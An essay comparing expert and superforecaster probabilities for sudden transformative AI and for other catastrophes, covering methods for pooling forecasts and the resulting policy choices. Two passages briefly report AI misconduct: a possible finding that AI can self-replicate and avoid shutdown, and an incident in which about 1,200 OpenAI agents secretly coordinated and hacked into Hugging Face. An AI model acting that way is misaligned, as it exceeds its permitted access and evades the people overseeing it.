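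Experts think smaller AI disasters are far more likely. They give a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters give 70%. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would be more than ten million times as deadly as one that killed 50 people. Panellists disagreed about what would happen between the smaller disasters and one that large, and some expected early disasters to lead to safety rules before anything worse could happen.

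### AGI by 2050, with conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May survey about the arrival of AGI. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

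The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gives 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives. People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think. Without that condition, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and don't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

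In the same survey, the Institute asked about AI's impact on society, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%.

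Levels 9 and 10 together are about the closest these surveys come to transformative AI as defined here, and experts give them a 35% chance within fifteen years. The forecast for catastrophe from any cause in the rapid future is 15% by 2100, which implies only about 3% by 2040 at a constant rate. On those figures, sudden transformative AI would be more likely than catastrophe if more than about one in eleven such transformations were sudden. Level 9 is a somewhat looser standard, though, since the Institute has also used the printing press as an example of it, and printing spread over centuries.

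Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered this question in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade, like the credit card, as the most likely outcome, but nine months later they most often chose a technology of the century.

### How fast they expect the world to change

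Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report that experts who assumed rapid AI progress forecast economic growth of only about 4% a year, far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

So experts can expect AI to match agriculture in importance without expecting an economic explosion. They may think that its largest effects will be in science, politics or daily life and won't show up in output, or that companies and governments will take decades to adopt it. Either way, the definition now matters a great deal. If transformative AI means a change in how people live, the panel makes a sudden version look more likely than catastrophe unless suddenness is rare. If it means growth above 30%, a central forecast of 4% suggests that even a gradual version is improbable. (It doesn't show how improbable, because a forecaster whose central estimate is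 4% may still give 30% a chance of one in ten.)

A smaller study shows how much of the disagreement about AI is about speed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk.) The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median worried expert gave it 20%.

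Yet the two groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried experts gave 88%. They differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median date of 2045 among the worried experts and 2450 among the sceptics.

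The sceptics expected AI to become better than people at nearly all valuable thinking this century, and then to take about 350 years or more to displace them. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Many began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts reasoned instead from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others.

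The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a collapse in population and a severe drop in well-being. Quoting the sceptics' 0.12% as evidence that AI is safe leaves out their 30% forecast for the longer period.

Researchers who build AI also disagree about how fast it will advance. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews. Eleven mentioned limited computing power as a possible constraint.

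One researcher at an AI company compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, beyond which he couldn't see. Another company researcher thought the change was gradual and already under way, and that people were wrong to imagine that "one day somebody will try it and get it working". Overall, researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research more often than academics did, and academics were more sceptical of an explosion.

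The split between company researchers and academics over an intelligence explosion may reflect evidence or culture. Company researchers have seen earlier objections fail as models improved, and their managers encourage them to discuss the subject. Their employers also want to impress investors. One interviewee said an academic who raises it risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in an explosion are also more likely to join a company that is trying to cause one.

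The interviews also bear on warning time. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. If the first group is right, even steady progress could look sudden from outside. But the interviews don't give a probability of sudden transformation. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some of them through personal contacts and recommendations, and used an AI system to help classify many of the participants' positions.

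### The figures side by side

The table lists the main forecasts. "Window" means how quickly the event has to happen once it starts. The last row is the Metaculus forecast mentioned earlier in connection with Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate.

| Question | Window | Horizon | Group and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 5 years | 2100 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 9.05% |
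| Catastrophe, any cause | 5 years | 2100 | Tournament experts, 2022 | 20% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2100 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 5 years | 2100 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 5 years | 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | None | 2050 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% |
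| Catastrophe, any cause, if AI progress is rapid | 5 years | 2100 | Panel experts, May–June 2026 | 15% |
| Catastrophe from AI, if progress is rapid | 5 years | 2100 | Panel experts, May–June 2026 | 10% |
| Catastrophe from AI, if progress is slow | 5 years | 2100 | Panel experts, May–June 2026 | 2% |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | None | 2100 | Panel experts, April–May 2026 | 80% |
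| AI at least as important as agriculture | None | 2040 | Panel experts, April–May 2026 | 35% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | None | 2100 | Worried experts, 2023 | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | None | 2100 | Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% |
| World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | 4 years and 1 year | None | Metaculus users, after the 2021 debate | 69% |

The 2022 catastrophe rows are directly comparable because they share a threshold, a window and a horizon. The panel's two rows on catastrophe from AI are also directly comparable. The 2023 rows are not comparable with the others, because an event that killed a third of humanity would count as a catastrophe in the other studies but not as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 study.

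The best comparison between AI and catastrophe comes from the superforecasters, who gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 3.85% chance of catastrophe by the same year. The panel's 80% and 15% aren't directly comparable, because only the 15% assumes rapid progress. In that scenario AI already surpasses people by 2030, and the remaining uncertainty is how fast the world would change in response.

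Only the Metaculus row measures suddenness. It leaves a 31% chance of a fast takeoff. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 20.5% gives about 6% for sudden transformative AI by 2050, compared with less than 4% for catastrophe. This estimate combines forecasts from two different groups and assumes that AGI always leads to a takeoff. If AGI had only an even chance of ever making world output double in a year, the 6% would fall to about 3%, and catastrophe would be slightly more likely. A few of the slow takeoffs would also meet the two-year test for sudden onset, which would raise the figure for AI.

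### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Institute summarised how the forecasts scored in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them in the bottom 3% of participants.

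Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
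| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results is two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. All four reflect the same surge in language models, so together they are much closer in strength to a single result than to four independent ones, which would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

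Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology, which partly offsets their errors on AI. Both groups expected too much progress. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change helped them with hydrogen but hurt them with AI, and their forecast of sudden transformative AI depends on the same habit.

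Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. They would probably do badly at predicting a sudden transformation or a catastrophe, since both are breaks with the past almost by definition.

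Newer forecasts of AI look better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, partly because some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend. A one-year forecast is much easier than a three-year one, so these results don't show that forecasters have corrected their earlier error.

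The panel has already had one such test in 2026. In its April and May survey, the Institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

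### Who took part

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of people who study these risks. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People already worried about extinction are also presumably keener to spend months forecasting it. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who remained were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which could make their estimates higher than the average expert's.

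Superforecasters are also a select group, who earned the title in earlier tournaments or on a public forecasting website, mostly by answering geopolitical questions. Many know one another and have discussed forecasts together for years, so a group of eighty provides fewer than eighty independent opinions.

Reciprocal scores measure how well participants guess what others will say, so they may not identify the better judges. Superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may show only that they know their own group. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts, but that median comes from only five people. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 1.82%, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters.

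Participants who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from nuclear weapons and pathogens as high. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how fragile people think the world is in general, which a better understanding of AI wouldn't change.

### Very small numbers

The wording of a question can enormously change the answers people give about very unlikely events. When the Institute asked the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it instead gave examples of very rare events and asked for odds, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

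Superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, should be less easily swayed, and an Institute employee expected experts to be steadier too because most had already formed views. Neither claim comes with a measurement of the size of the effect in those groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, acknowledged more broadly that forecasters don't yet know how to elicit good estimates of low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

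Question wording affects the two sides of the comparison unequally. Someone who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 may well be wrong, but different wording is unlikely to change that answer to one in a million. For catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters' 0.01% for AI is only one decimal place away from a more alarming 0.1%, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference. Wording matters less for the 2100 forecasts, since most are at least 1%.

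### From a few years to a century

It is still unclear whether superforecasters' skill at short-range questions carries over to forecasts about the next century, and the first evidence gives little reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risk.

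More discussion doesn't seem to bring the two groups much closer either. In the 2023 study, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried experts 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds.

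Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar body that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Learning whether one of the best candidates will occur would, on average, close only about 1 of the roughly 23 percentage points between the groups' median estimates.

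Another question that mattered to the worried experts was whether two major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year. Karger suggested that they expected such a war to speed up investment in AI and so increase its dangers. On this account, a war that brought one kind of catastrophe closer would also give them reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

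## From probabilities to decisions

The likelier of two events need not deserve more preparation. It also matters how much harm each would do, how much of that harm preparation would prevent, and how much has to be ready beforehand because there will be no time once the event begins. Suppose an event has probability *P* and would cause a loss *L*. A given budget prevents a share *e* of that loss if the work starts now, and waiting until the event begins would forfeit a share *w* of the benefit. Starting now instead of waiting is then worth

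P × L × e × w.

The table compares spending $10 billion on each event. The probabilities are close to the rough 24-year estimates in earlier sections, and the other inputs are only illustrative.

| | Sudden transformative AI | Sudden catastrophe without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6% | 3% |
| Average deaths if it happens | 120 million | 800 million |
| Share of deaths that preparation prevents | 10% | 10% |
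| Share of that benefit lost by waiting | 90% | 50% |
| Expected lives saved by starting now | 648,000 | 1.2 million |

In this example, sudden transformative AI is twice as likely as sudden catastrophe and leaves less time to act, but preparing for catastrophe saves almost twice as many lives. This is mainly because most of the sudden AI transformations kill nobody. AI kills a tenth of humanity in 15% of them, for an average of 120 million deaths per transformation. If AI killed everyone in those cases, the average would be about 1.2 billion, and preparing for AI would save more than five times as many lives as preparing for catastrophe.

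The comparison holds only for the next $10 billion. Preparation usually becomes less effective as spending rises, so a government would normally fund both. The table also leaves out AI's possible benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and any measure that delayed AI would delay the cures too.

*P* has to be the probability without the preparation in question. A reader replying to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave the example of an asteroid. If everyone were sure that a spacecraft would deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the spacecraft would be a terrible mistake. For AI the baseline is unclear, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway,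 in order to sell them.

An accurate forecast can still be of little use to a planner. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate the probability under each policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel took a step in that direction by comparing slow and rapid AI progress, but it didn't compare a prepared world with an unprepared one.

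For sudden events, *w* can be close to 1. In Li and colleagues' model of an intelligence explosion, the average notice ranged from about ten months to less than two weeks. A law that takes three years to pass would be too late even with ten months' notice, though a plan that officials could carry out in six months would be in time.

Governments can reduce the problem by making slow preparations early and deciding later whether to act. Sarma and colleagues give the example of support for people who lose their jobs to AI. A government can wait for actual job losses before paying out, but it needs years to set up retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep between jobs.

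### Which average to use

Forecasts of both events differ so widely that the method of combining them can change the decision. Suppose three people give a catastrophe a 0.1%, 1% and 30% chance. The ordinary average is 10.4%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root. This gives odds of about 1 to 61, or 1.6%. For the same loss, the ordinary average justifies more than six times as much spending.

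The ordinary average makes sense if one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today, and another gives it one in a trillion. If each engineer is equally likely to be right, the chance of collapse is 25%. The geometric mean is about one in a million, which would make the bridge seem safe enough to cross. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean is 3.2%.

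The geometric mean makes more sense if each forecaster has part of the evidence or has read the same evidence imperfectly. It depends heavily on how low the very low forecasts are, which barely affects the ordinary average. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1.0%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the ordinary average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.3%.

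It also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose all three forecasters in the first example learn something that triples their odds. Their geometric mean becomes 4.7%, the same as tripling the odds of the pooled 1.6%. The ordinary average of their new forecasts is 19.8%, but tripling the odds of the old average gives 25.8%. Defenders of the ordinary average can reply that the evidence should also increase their trust in the forecaster who most expected it. Adjusting the weights to reflect that trust removes the difference.

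On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean did slightly better than the ordinary average. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, was 0.116, compared with 0.122. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the score by more than the choice of average did. Few questions on the site concern events as rare as a global catastrophe, so the result only weakly supports using the geometric mean here.

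*'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how much can depend on the choice. The essay was entered in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15%, assuming AGI arrives. The fund considered 3% low enough to require a major change of direction. The essay reports a survey of 42 people in online communities that discuss AI risk, who estimated the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Asked directly about the whole event, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

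The author then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were above 50%. Many were low because high answers can't make up for a very low one. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% multiply to 1.3%. The geometric mean of the odds across all the simulations was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. The ordinary average was 9.6%.

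The two figures come from the same simulations but fall on opposite sides of the fund's 3% threshold. Critics argued that if the simulations represent worlds we might live in, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average over those worlds. That seems right for a decision about spending, because most of the expected harm is in the rare high-risk worlds. The author only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the spread of results.

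A more serious objection is that the simulation mixes answers from different people. Suppose Ann gives every step 10% and Ben gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Ann and 94% for Ben, an average of 47%. Choosing between Ann and Ben at random for each step gives an average of 2.6%, because most combinations include several of Ann's low answers. In the real survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the ordinary average from 9.6% to about 17% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

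The essay's advice to funders holds despite both objections. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, a plan designed for the average risk may suit neither case, and finding out which is true could be very valuable.

### When the argument may be wrong

Pooling doesn't help if all the forecasters rely on the same faulty argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

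P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

When the argument yields a tiny number, the second term of this sum can be much larger than the first. Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, and objects that the estimate is far more likely than that to be wrong. Suppose one in a thousand such arguments is flawed, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The total is then one in a billion. That is 10^31 times Mangano's limit, and with about eight billion people at risk, it amounts to about eight expected deaths.

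The same correction applies to confident low estimates of transformative AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave it a 0.4% chance by 2043. If there is a 10% chance that their argument is flawed and, if so, a 20% chance of transformative AI by then, the total is about 2.4%, of which 2 percentage points come from the possibility of error.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is about 0.06%. The estimates for both events rise about sixfold, so allowing for error can strengthen the case for preparing without changing which event looks more likely.

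Anyone could inflate a low estimate this way by assuming a high risk if the argument fails, so that assumption has to be justified separately. It would be hard to justify for asteroids, because astronomers' estimates rest on thousands of smaller impacts and an error in their model would probably change the rate by a modest factor. Mid-range forecasts also change little. For example, a 30% forecast with a 10% chance of being flawed, and a 5% risk if it is, becomes 27.5%. A low estimate is much safer to rely on when a second argument with different assumptions supports it, because both arguments would have to fail.

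### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The chance that an argument is flawed is usually a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as one reason forecasts of extinction from AI can't justify public policy. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and think private decision-makers may find them helpful. But they argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that in a liberal democracy this justification shouldn't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose definite burdens on many people because of a speculative danger.

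They recognise only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, theory and personal judgement. In their view, past cases don't work because extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. Theory works for asteroids, where physics and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how much dust would darken the sky, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or governance. That leaves personal judgement, which differed greatly between forecasters in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the probability given by the least worried quarter of superforecasters.

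Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

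Those numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule, and only about 1,000 of those would be about events with a true chance below 1%. The exaggeration could therefore be detected with a test that asks only about rare events, although skill at forecasting ordinary rare events might not extend to AI.

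Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study and forecast it. Some scoring rules may add to the bias. They give an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but leave these aside because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

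Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that even a 1% risk can seem to policymakers to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, because billions of lives are at stake. If the loss also includes everyone who might have lived in the future, almost any probability can seem to justify such measures. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which the smallest chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

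One reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm, rejecting it as too expensive implies that the harm has a probability below 1%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without data from large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, which is also a choice.

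This is a good answer to anyone who rejects rough probabilities altogether. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy, since a government may need a better reason to ban something than to fund a laboratory. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also says that Pascal's problem doesn't arise for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, but critics dispute whether those probabilities are believable.

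Another of the essay's readers argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and that they would increase the danger. A policy that helps when the risk is negligible should also be tested against the possibility that the risk is high.

Stating probabilities as numbers can at least expose misunderstandings. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she gave AI only a 15% chance of causing doom. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times smaller. They see this as evidence that people turn numbers back into vague feelings, but if Khan had said only that the risk was low, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

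Their objection applies more strongly to extinction than to a sudden transformation. They support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because those happen often enough for forecasters to build a record. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought the definition, which was based on exams, was too weak to matter. Forecasts of a sudden transformation fall between milestones and extinction, because forecasters can build a record on the steps that lead to it but not on the transformation itself.

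### Choosing without an agreed probability

A range of probabilities is often enough to make a choice. The table gives illustrative total costs, in billions of dollars, for three levels of preparation. The totals include the preparation and any damage.

| Preparation | No sudden transformation | Sudden transformation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| Moderate | 10 | 150 |
| Heavy | 60 | 100 |

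Moderate preparation has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a sudden transformation is anywhere between 2.8% and 50%. Two officials who put the chance at 5% and 40% can therefore agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the probability. Someone who puts it at 1% would choose no preparation, so a range of estimates helps only when the same policy is best across most of it.

A planner can also choose without assigning probabilities, by picking the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for the future that actually happens. The worst-case regret is 400 with no preparation, 50 with moderate preparation and 60 with heavy preparation, so the planner would again choose moderate preparation. But the planner still has to judge probability when deciding which futures to include, for example by leaving out an alien invasion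 because it seems too unlikely.

Sarma and colleagues recommend planning of this kind. (Language models did most of the drafting of their study, under the researchers' direction.) Defence planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and the researchers suggest treating AI the same way. They separate measures that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, from those that depend on the timeline. Strict safety rules in the near term, for instance, make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon.

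The study also describes the downsides of preparing too much. Money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, and someone who considers only the worst case can justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source development and hinder AI tools that help defenders. People tend to overlook these downsides because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

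### Preparing for an explosion or responding to it

Chan and colleagues want governments to plan for an intelligence explosion before it starts, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. Governments would then activate the plans as evidence appears. Their most immediate concern is that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and current reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures of how much of their AI research they have automated and how fast it is progressing. Independent inspectors could also work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

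Other proposals would give governments ways to slow an explosion. Regulators could limit how far capabilities rise within a given period, or require companies to test automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. The paper cites an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is a reason to improve containment, but it isn't evidence that an explosion is near. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

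The alternative is to build general resilience and act on AI when stronger evidence arrives. Whether that works depends on how likely a timely warning is. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm in a sudden transformation, which has a 6% chance of happening. Building it now is worth $5 billion on average. If the government waits, it avoids the cost in most futures but gets the benefit only if clear signs appear early enough. If the chance of such signs is *q*, waiting is worth 0.06 × *q* × $99 billion on average, which exceeds $5 billion only if *q* is above about 84%.

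False alarms would make waiting less attractive, while the chance to design a better safeguard later would make it more attractive. The threshold also depends on the safeguard's cost. If it cost $5 billion, waiting would be better whenever *q* was above about 18%. Cheap safeguards that take a long time to build are therefore worth starting now, while waiting makes more sense for expensive restrictions that a government can impose quickly.

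Better reporting appeals to both sides because it raises *q*. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, which is hard if only the companies have that evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans that assume long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research or can complete several-week software projects on its own. Anthropic's 26% is about halfway to the first threshold, but it covers only one company. Sarma and colleagues advise against responding automatically to such thresholds, because AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable and policy changed little.

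The remaining dispute is mostly about limits on development, which are the measures most likely to matter if an explosion leads quickly to a loss of control, and the hardest to justify if it doesn't. A reasonable compromise would be to prepare the legal powers and the means of checking compliance without yet imposing limits. Opponents could still object that governments tend to use powers once they have them.

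Some measures would help with both sudden transformative AI and other catastrophes. Faster production of vaccines and treatments, better ventilation and wastewater monitoring would help against both natural pandemics and pathogens designed with AI. Food reserves would save lives after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an AI-driven cyberattack that stopped deliveries. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about AI incidents and agree on what to report, which could also reduce the risk that a false alarm starts a war.

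Measures that help in both kinds of catastrophe are easier to justify because their benefits add up. Suppose a stockpile costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm in a catastrophe, whether AI or something else caused it. The stockpile is worth buying if the combined probability is at least 5%. A 3% chance of a catastrophe from AI wouldn't be enough alone, nor would a 3% chance of one from other causes, but together they come to about 6%.

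Other measures, such as asteroid surveys and inspections of AI companies, help with only one of the two. General resilience measures such as food stocks and vaccine factories would be of little use if an AI system had already taken control of the institutions that run them, so preparing for that danger requires measures aimed at AI.
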